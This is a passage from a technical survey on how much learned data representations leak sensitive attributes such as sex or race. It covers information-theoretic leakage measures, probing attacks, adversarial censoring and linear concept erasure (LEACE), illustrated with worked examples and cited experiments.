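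This leak comes from the correct answer to the task, so no encoder can prevent it without making the predictions worse. Stadler and colleagues call it fundamental leakage. People who use a service have to reveal at least the label, so they cannot hide anything that follows from it. Comparing an attacker who has both Z and Y with one who has only Y shows what the representation adds. If the first attacker is right 85% of the time and the second 80%, the representation adds log₂(0.85/0.80), or 0.09 bits, to the 0.68 bits from the label.

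Fundamental leakage can be hard to foresee. Stadler and colleagues measured it in LFWA+, a collection of about 13,000 face photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "attractive". The label "attractive" has a correlation of −0.31 with the label "male", so a system that outputs only its prediction of attractiveness also reveals something about a person's perceived gender. The attacker's gain was small here, but few users would expect any. A provider cannot list every attribute linked to a label, but Stadler and colleagues suggest that it could at least test the most sensitive ones and tell users the results.

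The gain can also understate what an attacker learns. If 95% of patients do not have diabetes, an attacker who learns everyone's status with certainty gains only log₂(1/0.95), or 0.07 bits, because guessing "no diabetes" for everyone was already right 95% of the time. The gain is zero if "no diabetes" remains the best guess for every patient, even if the data raise one patient's probability of diabetes from 5% to 40%, which an insurer would find very useful.

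### Attributes that nobody listed

All these calculations require someone to name S. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) studies cases where that is unrealistic. For example, the timing of keystrokes sent over a network gives clues about what a person is typing, and the network's designer can't know whether an eavesdropper wants a password or something else. The paper defines maximal leakage as the largest gain any attacker can make in guessing any attribute. The attribute may be a fact that the record does not contain, such as a political affiliation that correlates with someone's movements, provided that Z is linked to the attribute only through X.

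There are infinitely many such attributes, but when X and Z have a finite number of possible values, maximal leakage has a simple formula:

log₂ Σ_z max_x P(z|x).

For each output z, one finds the highest probability with which any record produces it. The leakage is the logarithm of the sum of these probabilities over all outputs. If the encoder ignores the record, the sum is 1 and the leakage is zero. In the 80% example, with S as the input and Y as the output, the sum is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 and the leakage is 0.68 bits, the same as the gain.

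The formula covers unlisted attributes because S does not appear in it. Suppose an attacker who sees z guesses the value s. The probability that z occurs and the guess is right is Σ_x P(x) P(s|x) P(z|x). Replacing P(z|x) for every record with its largest value, max_x P(z|x), cannot lower this sum. The remaining factor, Σ_x P(x) P(s|x), equals P(s), which is at most the success rate of the best blind guess. Summing over z shows that the attacker's total success rate is at most the blind rate times Σ_z max_x P(z|x), for any attribute.

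Some attribute always reaches this limit or comes arbitrarily close to it, but it may not be the one the designer had in mind. Suppose that one of a hospital's 100 patients has an infection. A device reports whether a randomly chosen patient is infected, but gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. An attacker who wants to know whether that patient is infected should guess "no" whatever the device reports, so the gain is zero. Maximal leakage is nevertheless 0.68 bits, because an attacker who already knows who is infected can use the report to guess which patient the device tested. Naming the infected patient after a positive report and any other patient after a negative one raises the chance of being right from 1% to 1.6%. A designer who had listed only the infection as sensitive would have missed this leak.

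Issa and colleagues proved that maximal leakage stays the same if the attacker chooses the attribute after seeing Z, gets several guesses, or only needs an approximate guess. Computing it requires knowing which records are possible, but not how common each one is.

This generality makes the measure very strict. If an encoder uses no randomness, its maximal leakage is the logarithm of the number of different outputs it can produce. Replacing an exact age with one of eight age bands therefore leaks up to three bits. A neural encoder without added noise may give every record a different output, and its maximal leakage is then as high as that of the record itself. Reducing it requires random noise or fewer possible outputs.

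Stadler and colleagues' least-privilege principle caps the maximal leakage that remains when the attacker already knows the label. The cap excludes fundamental leakage, which comes from the label itself, but they proved that it still limits utility whenever the label is uncertain.

### Averages and worst cases

Mutual information is an average, so it can rank two leaks in the wrong order. Issa and colleagues illustrate this with an example from earlier work by Smith. In a version of that example, the secret key is 64 random bits. One device reveals the whole key if the key is a multiple of eight, which happens one time in eight, and otherwise reveals only that it is not. Another device always reveals the first nine bits.

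| Measure | Whole key, one time in eight | First nine bits, every time |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Chance of guessing the whole key | At least 1 in 8 | 1 in 36 quadrillion |
| Maximal leakage | 61 bits | 9 bits |

The device that gives away an eighth of all keys is slightly safer when measured by mutual information. Issa and colleagues proved that maximal leakage is never lower than mutual information and that the ratio between them has no upper limit. In the 80% example, maximal leakage is about 2.4 times as high. If Y and S agreed for only 55% of people, the attacker's gain would be 0.14 bits and the mutual information 0.007 bits, a ratio of 19. A company that reported 0.007 bits would appear to have leaked almost nothing, although a guess would now be right 55% of the time instead of 50%.

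Low enough mutual information between a sensitive attribute S and a representation Z limits how much Z can help an attacker guess S. Makhdoumi and colleagues proved that, for any bounded measure of the attacker's loss from wrong guesses, seeing Z reduces the average loss by at most a constant times the square root of the mutual information, I(S;Z). Halving this limit therefore requires cutting the mutual information to a quarter.

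Maximal leakage takes the worst case over attributes but still averages over outputs. By this measure, revealing whether a patient has had a prostate test, as in the earlier example, leaks at most 0.03 bits about sex, even though it makes sex certain for the few who have. Issa and colleagues accept this because they assume that the designer can tolerate a serious leak if it is rare enough, though the patients affected may disagree. Local differential privacy, which randomises each person's data before it leaves them, is stricter because it limits what every single output can reveal. Staab and colleagues list the choice between average and worst-case risk among the field's open questions.

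### Testing with a probe

Nobody can calculate these measures directly for a typical neural encoder, because the true probabilities are unknown. In practice, evaluators take the attacker's role and train a probe instead.

The tester trains the probe on people whose records were not used to train the encoder, then measures its accuracy on others. In Stadler and colleagues' experiments on faces, the attacker had a fifth of the photographs, with their labels. The probe was a random forest, which takes a vote among decision trees (here, 50), and it received both Z and the task label Y. For comparison, a label-only attacker guessed whichever value of S occurred more often with the given value of Y.

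A probe's accuracy means little unless it is compared with both a majority guess and a guess based on the label alone. In the 80% example, a probe with 84% accuracy is 34 percentage points above the majority guess, which is right 50% of the time, but only four points above the label-only guess, which is right 80% of the time. The first difference measures how much people reveal by using the service at all. The second measures how much of that comes from the encoder itself and could be prevented by a better one.

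A probe can prove that a representation leaks S, but not that it is safe. Gain and maximal leakage are defined for the best possible attacker, and an actual probe may do worse. Suppose that Z consists of two digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that S is "yes" exactly when they differ. A probe that examines the digits one at a time finds nothing, because half the people with a 1 in either position have S = "yes". A probe that compares the digits is right every time. An organisation that ran only the first probe would conclude that its encoder was safe, even though an attacker with a better classifier could recover S.

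Comparing a probe with the label-only guess helps catch some of these failures. A probe that has both Z and Y could ignore Z and do as well as the label-only attacker, so if it does worse, the problem is the probe. Trying several kinds of classifier also helps, and Stadler and colleagues chose the random forest because it outperformed the others they tested. But an attacker may have more labelled examples than the tester, and Staab and colleagues note that it is unclear how close such attacks come to the best possible one.

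Probes also work only for attributes that someone has thought of and labelled. Maximal leakage doesn't have this limit, but estimating it from examples takes a lot of data. Issa and colleagues showed that the number of samples has to grow at least in proportion to |Z| / (θ log |Z|), where |Z| is the number of possible outputs and θ is the probability of the rarest record. With 1,000 outputs and a rarest record that occurs once in a million, that is on the order of 100 million samples. If the encoder's output probabilities are known, as when it coarsens values or adds a specified amount of noise, the formula for maximal leakage gives the exact value without any samples.

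### Estimating mutual information

Another option is to estimate I(S;Z), or I(X;Z) for the whole record, with a neural network called a critic. The critic is trained to tell whether a pair of values comes from one person or two. The better it can do this, the more information the two values share. The usual formulas turn its scores into a lower bound on the mutual information, so a poorly trained critic produces a low estimate. Like a weak probe, it can make the representation seem to reveal less than it does.

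McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that better critics cannot fully solve the problem. If a method produces a lower bound from N samples and is right at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution, then with high probability its bound will be no higher than 2 ln N + 5 nats. With a million samples, that is about 47 bits, even if the true value is in the hundreds. One widely used formula shows why, because it contains an average that can depend almost entirely on events so rare that a sample will usually include none of them. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in a published proof that a popular neural estimator needs only a moderate number of samples.

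This limit matters for I(X;Z), which can be very large for images, but not for a yes-or-no attribute, where the mutual information is at most one bit. In either case, a lower bound is of limited use for privacy, because it can show that an encoder leaks at least a certain amount but can't rule out that it leaks more.

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of estimator on data with known mutual information and found that none was best in every case. Older methods based on the distances between neighbouring data points beat critics on data with few dimensions, but took too much computing to run on raw images. Critics worked with as few as 500 samples when the true mutual information was low, but failed when it was high. Estimators based on generative models, which learn to produce data similar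 to their training data, worked better at high values but needed the most samples and tended to overestimate when they had too few.

When Foresti and colleagues passed simple data through reversible transformations, which leave mutual information unchanged, every estimator they tested became much less accurate. This is a particular problem for privacy testing because an encoder could also rearrange sensitive information so that an estimator misses it, without removing any of it.

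Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, studied when neural estimates of mutual information are reliable. They found that the amount of data needed depends more on how many underlying factors link the two variables than on how many numbers each variable contains. With 500 numbers per variable but only a few shared factors, they obtained reliable estimates from as few as 256 samples. Their procedure stops training before the critic network starts to memorise the data, then repeats the estimate on smaller subsets to check and correct for drift with sample size. It reports a confidence interval or flags the estimate as unreliable. On a standard set of 40 test problems, it matched or beat the usual estimators, none of which gave such warnings.

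These checks would catch many bad estimates that a privacy audit might otherwise accept. They still depend on the link between the variables being simple and the critic being flexible enough to find it. Abdelaleem and colleagues point out that no method can estimate mutual information well for every distribution, so a low estimate is reassuring only if it is safe to assume that any leak has a form the critic can detect.

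## Training an encoder to hide a named attribute

A model trained to classify gender can also reveal race. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained a small neural network to classify gender from about 23,000 photographs of faces. The network did not receive the photographs' race labels, which were almost uncorrelated with gender. The researchers then trained a second network to predict race from the output of the first network's last hidden layer. It was right 62% of the time, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common race.

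Song and Shmatikov called this overlearning and found it in all seven of their datasets. A network that predicted patients' risk of death from records without ages still revealed which of nine age bands a patient belonged to in 33% of cases, compared with 16% for a blind guess. Training the gender network on faces of a single race barely reduced how well its output revealed the race of new faces.

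Song and Shmatikov compared a network trained to recognise the gender of a face with one trained to recognise race. The early layers of the two networks had learned very similar features early in training. Song and Shmatikov suspect that varied training data lead a network to learn general-purpose features that also serve other tasks. They suggest that there may be no set of features that reveals the gender of a face but not its race.

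Current medical models have the same problem. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) tested five encoders for brain scans, none of them trained to recognise sex. A probe recovered the patient's sex with a balanced accuracy of 68% to 95%, depending on the encoder and the dataset. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for men and for women, so random guessing would score 50%.

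### Training against an attacker

Censoring means training the encoder so that nobody can predict a named sensitive attribute from its output. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, did this by training the encoder against an attacker that tries to predict the attribute. They drew on research into fair representations, which aims to let anyone build a classifier on the data without discriminating. They also drew on domain adaptation, which looks for features that are the same in data from different sources, such as two hospitals. The mathematics is the same when the sensitive attribute takes the place of the source.

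Besides the encoder, the method uses a classifier that predicts Y from Z and an attacker that predicts S from Z. Training looks for

min (encoder, classifier) max (attacker) [ L_Y − λ L_S ],

where L_Y is the classifier's average loss and L_S is the attacker's. The loss on one record is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the right answer. It is 0 for a certain and correct answer and 0.69 for an even guess between two options. The attacker's weights change to reduce L_S, while the encoder's change to increase L_S and reduce L_Y. The weight λ sets how much task performance to give up for a given increase in the attacker's loss.

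Networks learn from gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if a number inside the network changed slightly. The software calculates them backwards, from the loss to the earliest layer, and moves every weight in the direction that reduces the loss. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), Ganin and Lempitsky put a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the attacker. This layer passes Z forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. A single ordinary training step then improves the attacker and makes the encoder's output harder to attack.

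Suppose that Z is a single number and that the encoder gives z = 2 for a woman who has the disease. The attacker multiplies z by a weight, currently 1, and converts the result into a probability of 0.88 that the patient is a woman. The classifier does the same with a weight of 0.5 and gives a probability of 0.73 that she has the disease. The gradient with respect to z is −0.119 for the attacker's loss and −0.134 for the classifier's. Both are negative, so a slightly higher z would lower both losses.

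The reversal layer turns the attacker's gradient of −0.119 into +0.119λ before it reaches the encoder. With λ = 1, the encoder receives −0.134 + 0.119 = −0.015, and its weights change so that z rises very slightly. With λ = 2, it receives −0.134 + 0.238 = +0.104, and z falls, which hides the patient's sex a little better but makes the disease a little harder to predict. In the same step, with a learning rate of 0.1, the attacker's weight rises from 1 to about 1.02, which makes it more confident about this patient. The process then repeats with other patients.

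The encoder and the attacker are hard to keep in balance during training. Edwards and Storkey found that the encoder gets only weak gradients from a very good attacker and uninformative ones from a very poor attacker. They usually updated the two in turn, but sometimes got better results by pausing the attacker when its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and pausing the encoder when the attacker's accuracy fell below one such as 60%. The encoder can also make every attacker fail by giving the same output for everyone, so the task term has to be strong enough to prevent that.

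The approach is still popular. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) describes it as the largest category of work on fairness in speech systems.

### Penalising the information directly

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, removed the attacker altogether. They started from the identity that also underlies Fischer's conditional entropy bottleneck, with S in place of the task label:

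I(S;Z) = I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|S).

The second term on the right is what Z reveals about the record to someone who already knows S.

Training therefore has to reduce the first term and increase the second. To increase the second, Moyer and colleagues added a decoder, a network trained to reconstruct the record from Z and the true value of S. The decoder receives the patient's sex separately, so including it in Z does not improve the reconstruction. A penalty on I(X;Z) discourages the encoder from keeping information that neither the decoder nor the classifier needs.

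The result is a variational bound, which replaces an unknown probability distribution with one that a network can learn:

I(S;Z) ≤ I(X;Z) − H(X|S) + reconstruction loss.

H(X|S) is the uncertainty about the record for someone who knows S. The encoder cannot change it, so the hospital can use the upper bound on leakage to guide training without knowing its value. But nobody knows H(X|S) for real medical records, so the hospital cannot use the bound to calculate how many bits about S remain. A poor decoder makes the bound higher than necessary but still valid, whereas a poor attacker makes the leakage look lower than it is.

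Moyer and colleagues tested the method on US census records, with income as the task label and gender as the sensitive attribute. Their representation hid gender better than an adversarial method's did, but not completely. An attacker recovered gender 77.6% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the adversarial method and 67.5% for a blind guess. Income predictions were also slightly more accurate than with the adversarial method.

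Both approaches need the value of S for the training records, though not for later patients. A hospital that has never recorded race would have to start collecting it, at least from some patients, to hide it. Someone also has to choose λ, and a higher value does not always give more privacy. Song and Shmatikov applied both methods to the same datasets and then attacked the results. The table shows how often the attacker guessed the hidden attribute correctly, in percent.

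| Task, and hidden attribute | Blind guess | No censoring | Adversarial | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face; race | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Risk of death from medical records; age band | 16.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 26.6 |
| Indoor or outdoor photograph; type of place | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 2.3 |

On the medical records, adversarial training barely changed the attacker's success rate but cut the accuracy of the main predictions from 84% to 80%. In a model that predicted people's ages from their tweets, it cut accuracy from 76% to 58%, while the share of authors the attacker could identify fell only from 38% to 34%.

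Increasing the weight on the adversarial term made race easier to infer from the faces. In the variational method, a higher λ did not reduce the leakage, and it stopped some models from learning their main task. The researchers attributed this to the reconstruction term, which dominated the other terms and kept information about the record in Z.

### Why a fresh attacker can succeed

The attacker used in training is an unreliable test of whether the attribute is hidden. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained an encoder to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative while hiding its author's race. The race labels were estimated from the author's location and choice of words. The tweets were split evenly between two racial groups, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the encoder wasn't trained to hide race,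 an attacker was right 64.5% of the time.

After training with gradient reversal, the attacker used in training had an accuracy of 49.0%, so the encoder appeared to hide race completely. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker of the same design on the same tweets. The new attacker's accuracy was 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in training. With an encoder trained for a second task, predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user, a new attacker identified race with 63.1% accuracy.

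This can happen because the attacker's average loss has two parts:

L_S = H(S|Z) + gap.

H(S|Z) is the uncertainty about S that remains for the best possible attacker, and the gap measures how much worse the current attacker does. Training rewards the encoder for increasing the sum of the two, which it can do either by removing information about S, which raises H(S|Z), or by only making that information harder for this particular attacker to find, which widens the gap.

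Suppose the attacker has learned that the encoder outputs positive numbers for women and negative numbers for men. If the encoder flips every sign, the attacker is wrong about everyone, but sex is as easy to infer from the output as before. If the encoder changes again each time the attacker learns the new rule, the attacker may never catch up. A new attacker trained after the encoder is finished has an easier job because the encoder no longer changes.

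Overfitting did not explain this, because fresh attackers also beat chance on the tweets used to train the encoder, with accuracies of 58% to 64% across the tasks and attributes. Rare words may have been part of the problem. Tweets for which the attackers consistently identified the author's race contained rarer words than tweets for which they were right only half the time, and the encoder had few examples from which to learn to hide such words.

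Elazar and Goldberg tried several ways to strengthen the training attacker. Using five attackers at once, each with different random starting weights, reduced the fresh attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%. With ten attackers, the encoder could not learn its main task. Larger attackers helped hide gender in one experiment but increased the leakage of race when race and sentiment were correlated. Resetting the attacker's weights at intervals did not improve the results further. No setting worked best in every case, and none removed the attribute completely.

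An attacker can also work around the censoring. Song and Shmatikov trained an uncensored model to recognise the sensitive attribute, then trained a small network to translate censored representations into the kind that model produces. This de-censoring step raised the attacker's accuracy on race from 53.3% to 59.4% against adversarial training, undoing about two-thirds of the protection. Against the variational method, accuracy rose by only one percentage point, probably because that method also discards other information about the record.

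Newer adversarial methods fail the same test. In *PASS*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied six of them to motion-sensor data from phones, aiming to recognise activities such as walking while hiding the person's gender and identity. They scored attackers from 0 (a blind guess) to 100 (the accuracy possible with unprotected data). On gender, the training attackers scored between 0 and 18, and fresh attackers scored between 56 and 66. On identity, the highest score was 7 for the training attackers and 50 for the fresh ones.

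### Splitting a model between a phone and a server

Censoring matters most when the encoder runs on a person's own device. In split inference, as *DRAG* (2025) describes it, the device runs the first part of a model and sends the resulting features to a server, which runs the rest. This can save time and battery power, and allows the use of models too large for a phone, such as the language models studied in *What Does the Server See?* (2026). In the hospital example, the patient's phone would compute Z, and the record would never leave the phone.

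*InfoCensor* (Zheng and Li, 2022) assumes that the server does its job honestly but may try to infer sensitive attributes from the features. The server may also be able to run the encoder, since the provider distributes it to many users. With the encoder and a set of labelled examples, the server can train a new attacker.

A phone can save computing by running only the first few layers. But features from early layers retain more of the input, and *InfoDecom* (2025) notes that protecting them takes heavy noise, which harms the predictions. Song and Shmatikov's experiments also suggest that early layers are harder to protect without losing accuracy. At their strongest setting, censoring the last layer of a gender classifier reduced its accuracy by less than one percentage point, while censoring the first reduced it by 45 points. At half that strength, censoring the first layer reduced accuracy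 by only 1.7 points, so the loss depends partly on tuning.

*InfoDecom* removes redundant information from the features before adding noise, which leaves less to protect. Zheng and Li also add noise on the device, and their encoder learns how much to use. Because they know the distribution of the noise, they can estimate I(S;Z) without training another network. A low I(S;Z) limits every attacker, which is stronger assurance than defeating one particular attacker, but the organisation still has to estimate it from a limited set of examples. In Zheng and Li's tests on medical records, faces and tweets, their method performed better overall than adversarial training and the variational method.

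Some defences aim to stop the server from reconstructing the input. *TrustCLIP* (2026) trains image features against an attacker that tries to reconstruct the image, and reports that two other kinds of reconstruction attacker also failed. This does not show that the features hide a person's sex, because an attacker could infer it without producing a recognisable face.

Retesting with a stronger attacker can change which method looks best. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) studies image features sent from a device to a receiver. It compares an adversarial method with one that erases the attribute repeatedly during training. On images of celebrity faces, an ordinary attacker found 55.2% leakage with both methods. With a larger attacker trained for ten times as long, measured leakage rose to 57.1% for the adversarial method and fell to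 53.5% for the erasure method. A stronger attacker should find at least as much leakage, and the paper attributes part of the fall to the attacker overfitting. Each method had only three training runs, so the difference is suggestive at best.

### Results on faces, voices and movement

Chen and colleagues' own method, PASS, replaces each recording with one of 4,096 real recordings from the training set, chosen at random with probabilities learned by a neural network. The training uses no attacker. It favours replacements that have the same task label as the original but give no clue to its sensitive attribute. A recording of a man walking might be replaced with one of a woman walking, or of another man walking.

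In the motion-sensor test, fresh attackers scored 0 on both gender and identity, and activity recognition kept 98% of its advantage over a blind guess. On recordings of spoken digits, the method hid gender completely and kept 96% of the advantage in recognising the digit. On celebrity faces, an attacker scored 5 on gender, compared with 83 to 100 for the six adversarial methods. The method also removed other detail, although it was meant to preserve general features. On the same scale, the voice recordings kept only 46% of the information about accent and 28% of that about age. That loss may be welcome for data minimisation. However, the system releases real recordings of the people in its training set, who would also need protection.

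Systems that recognise individuals are harder to censor, because anyone who can identify a person from Z can look up that person's sex. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) proved in *TEMPER* that a face template cannot be independent of gender if one can always recover the identity from it. They therefore count only attacks on people whose templates the attacker has not already seen with a label.

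A censored encoder may hide the attribute by removing nearly all other information as well. *TraceDiffusion* (2026) applied gradient reversal to a face-recognition encoder to hide 40 attributes. It measured leakage by the AUC, the probability that an attacker ranks a random person with an attribute above a random person without it, so 0.5 is chance. Gradient reversal reduced the average AUC from 0.89 to 0.64, but the encoder then found the right person in only 0.1% of searches, even among the people it had trained on. With a penalty based on an estimate of mutual information, 78% of searches succeeded, but the AUC fell only to 0.84.

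Öztürk and colleagues got a much better trade-off by training a small transformation of finished face templates, without changing the recognition network. They rewarded the transformation for making the training attacker uncertain instead of wrong, which removes the incentive to flip signs. They started from a compressed version of the templates that was already enough to tell people apart, and added a term to keep templates of the same person similar. They then trained fresh attackers of four kinds and reported the results of the most successful.

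With gender leakage of at most 52.5%, the system still recognised 82.4% of genuine matches, at a setting where it wrongly accepted one in 1,000 pairs of different people. Without protection it recognised 97.6%. Compressing the templates until gender leakage was equally low reduced recognition to 5.1%. Starting training from random weights raised gender leakage from 51.7% to 65.8% at one of the stronger privacy settings.

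Results also vary between biometric systems. In *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026) tested systems that recognise people by their voice, gaze, gait or typing. An adversarial method reduced gender leakage from one voice system from 86.1% to 52.1%, while the system's error rate rose only from 0.90% to 0.97%. With one typing system, the same method raised gender leakage from 62.7% to 65.2% and reduced accuracy. The researchers concluded that the initial amount of leakage matters less than how the information is arranged. A method can remove gender without much damage if it occupies a separate part of the representation, but in the typing data it was mixed with the features that identify people.

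In medical speech, it is sometimes hard to judge how much hiding an attribute harms task performance, because the task is difficult to begin with. *Speaker-Disentangled Remote Speech Detection of Asthma and COPD Exacerbations* (2026) used adversarial training to hide who was speaking in recordings of people with lung disease. Accuracy in matching speakers fell from 69% to 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The AUC for detecting a flare-up stayed at 0.60, but it was already so close to chance that it had little room to fall.

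Baser, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2025) report in *WavShape* that their speech encoder removed up to 81% of the mutual information with sensitive attributes and kept 97% of the information relevant to the task. These figures come from a neural estimator that gives a lower bound on mutual information, so the true leakage may be higher.

Even with several fresh attackers, the result of a test depends on the data they learn from. Öztürk and colleagues first trained their attackers on one collection of faces and tested them on another. When they instead trained attackers on people from the test collection, the leakage of ethnicity from one version of their templates rose from 36% to 53%. Guessing at random among the four groups would score 25%. The version that best hid ethnicity from these attackers still had a leakage of 28.7%.

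## Erasing an attribute from finished representations

Censoring requires training the encoder. A hospital that uses a ready-made X-ray model may be unable to retrain it, and may also have years of stored representations it wants to share. Concept erasure edits the encoder's output without changing the encoder. The hospital works out the edit once, using representations of patients whose sensitive attribute it knows, then applies the edit to each representation before sharing it.

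### Projecting out what a probe finds

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection. It starts with a linear probe, which multiplies each number in a representation z by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction w, and the probe's prediction depends only on how far z lies along it. If w has length 1, the edit replaces z with

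z − (w·z) w.

Every patient then has the same position along w, so the probe makes the same prediction for all of them. The method trains a new probe on the edited representations, removes its direction too, and repeats until a new probe does no better than a blind guess.

One round of removal is rarely enough. Suppose women score one point higher than men, on average, on two measurements, but the second is much noisier. The first probe relies mostly on the first measurement, so removing the probe's direction leaves most of the difference in the second measurement, where the next probe can use it.

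Ravfogel and colleagues first tried this on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy in telling male-associated words from female-associated ones fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85.0%.

Each round also discards a dimension, which can substantially reduce accuracy on the task. In one experiment, the researchers predicted people's professions from a collection of nearly 400,000 online biographies while hiding gender. They used 300 probes on representations from BERT, an early language model, and accuracy on professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. They also followed Elazar and Goldberg's setup with tweets, predicting sentiment while hiding the author's race. Accuracy on sentiment fell only from 76% to 75% when race and sentiment were unrelated, but it fell from 84% to 67% when 80% of the positive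 tweets and 20% of the negative ones came from Black authors.

Many of these rounds were probably unnecessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed a single direction, the difference between the average representations of the two groups. This protected word embeddings against linear probes about as well as 35 rounds did, and it disturbed the other information less.

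### The smallest linear edit

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if every group has the same mean representation. A linear probe's average score for women equals its score on their mean representation, so if women and men have the same mean representation, every linear probe gives both groups the same average score.

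The proof also requires the loss to be convex, meaning that the loss for an average of two predictions is never higher than the average of their losses. Replacing each patient's score with their group's average therefore cannot increase the expected loss. Since the two group averages are equal, this replacement gives every patient the same score, so the probe cannot do better than a constant guess.

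LEACE is an edit that makes the means equal. For an attribute with two values, its formula reduces to

z − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

Here μ is the mean of all the representations, δ is the difference between the two groups' means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each number in a representation varies and how it correlates with the others. The term δᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ) scores how much more a patient's representation z resembles one group than the other. The edit moves z along δ in proportion to that score, just enough to make the two groups' means equal. It requires no training because the formula uses only means and covariances.

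Belrose and colleagues proved that LEACE changes the representations less, in mean squared distance, than any other affine edit (a linear map plus a constant) that equalises the means. This remains true when the distance weights some directions more than others. But a small change in distance can still cause a large loss for the task, because the formula doesn't use the task label.

After LEACE was applied to BERT's representations of the biographies, linear classifiers could predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy on professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. LEACE removes one direction for an attribute with two values, while the older method removed hundreds.

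### An edit that removes the task signal too

In this example, each representation has two numbers, z₁ and z₂. Half the patients are women, and half of each sex have the disease. The second number is unrelated to either fact, and the first has these values:

| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Men | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The mean of z₁ is 1 for women and −1 for men, and the sexes differ in no other way. LEACE sets z₁ to 0 for everyone, and nullspace projection does the same in one round. This prevents anyone from inferring a patient's sex, but it also prevents them from predicting the disease. Before the erasure, a linear classifier could predict the disease correctly for 75% of patients, and a table of the four values could do so for all of them.

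No other linear edit would help, because any that equalises the means must discard z₁. If z₂ were correlated with z₁, LEACE would replace z₁ with its best linear prediction from z₂, which might restore some of the signal. A nonlinear edit could keep all of the signal by outputting 1 for the values 1.5 and −0.5, and 0 for the other two. This output identifies the disease exactly and contains no information about sex.

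### What a linear guarantee leaves open

Suppose the representation is a single number, normally distributed with a mean of zero for both sexes and a variance of 1 for men and 9 for women. LEACE changes nothing because the means are already equal. A linear probe trained in the usual way gives every patient a 50% probability of being a woman.

But the women's values are typically three times as far from zero as the men's. An attacker who guesses "woman" whenever the number is more than 1.57 from zero classifies 88% of men and 60% of women correctly, or 74% of patients overall. An attacker who adds up the squares of ten independent numbers like this one would be right about 99% of the time.

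Even a rule with a single cut-off can beat chance here. Guessing "woman" only when the number is above 1.57 is right for 62% of patients. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers convex losses, such as those used in training, and the error rate is not convex.

Real representations have the same weakness. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to representations of celebrity photographs from four image encoders, using 85 pairs of a task and a hidden attribute. On new photographs, linear attackers predicted the hidden attribute with an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, while neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

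The linear attackers did a little better than chance because the guarantee holds only for the data used to compute the edit, and the group means in new data differ slightly. On the original data, a linear probe scores exactly 0.5 by construction, so an organisation that runs its privacy test on those data will always pass.

### When the attribute and the task are linked

He and colleagues also studied 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. The two are closely linked. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube, compared with 11% of those without.

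A useful linear score for collapsed lungs should be higher, on average, in the group where 88% of patients have one than in the group where 11% do, but LEACE forces the two averages to be equal. If the score normally puts sick patients d points above healthy ones, the edit has to shift the groups by (0.88 − 0.11) × d, or 0.77d, relative to each other. A sick patient with a tube then scores only 0.23d above a healthy patient without one.

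He and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable. If the task label and the attribute are associated, no edit can keep a linear task signal while making the means equal both in the whole population and among patients with the same diagnosis. They proposed a variant, TC-LEACE, that equalises the means only within each diagnosis. It removes up to two directions and leaves what the diagnosis implies about the tube, which is the fundamental leakage that Stadler and colleagues described. Both labels are needed to compute the edit, but not to apply it to a new patient.

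The table shows AUCs for the main X-ray encoder. The attacker knows the diagnosis and tries to tell which patients with the same diagnosis have a tube.

| | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Attacker who knows the diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

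LEACE harmed linear classifiers the most, and it did more damage than TC-LEACE without giving any more protection among cases with the same diagnosis. Neither method came close to hiding the tube. TC-LEACE had little advantage on the celebrity photographs, where most pairs of attributes were only weakly linked.

After LEACE, the X-ray representations still added information beyond the diagnosis, as the 0.771 in the table shows, but an audit could miss this. An attacker without the diagnosis had an AUC of 0.804, less than the 0.886 available from the diagnosis alone, so the representations appeared to add nothing. A fair test has to give the attacker the task label and report the results separately for each value of it.

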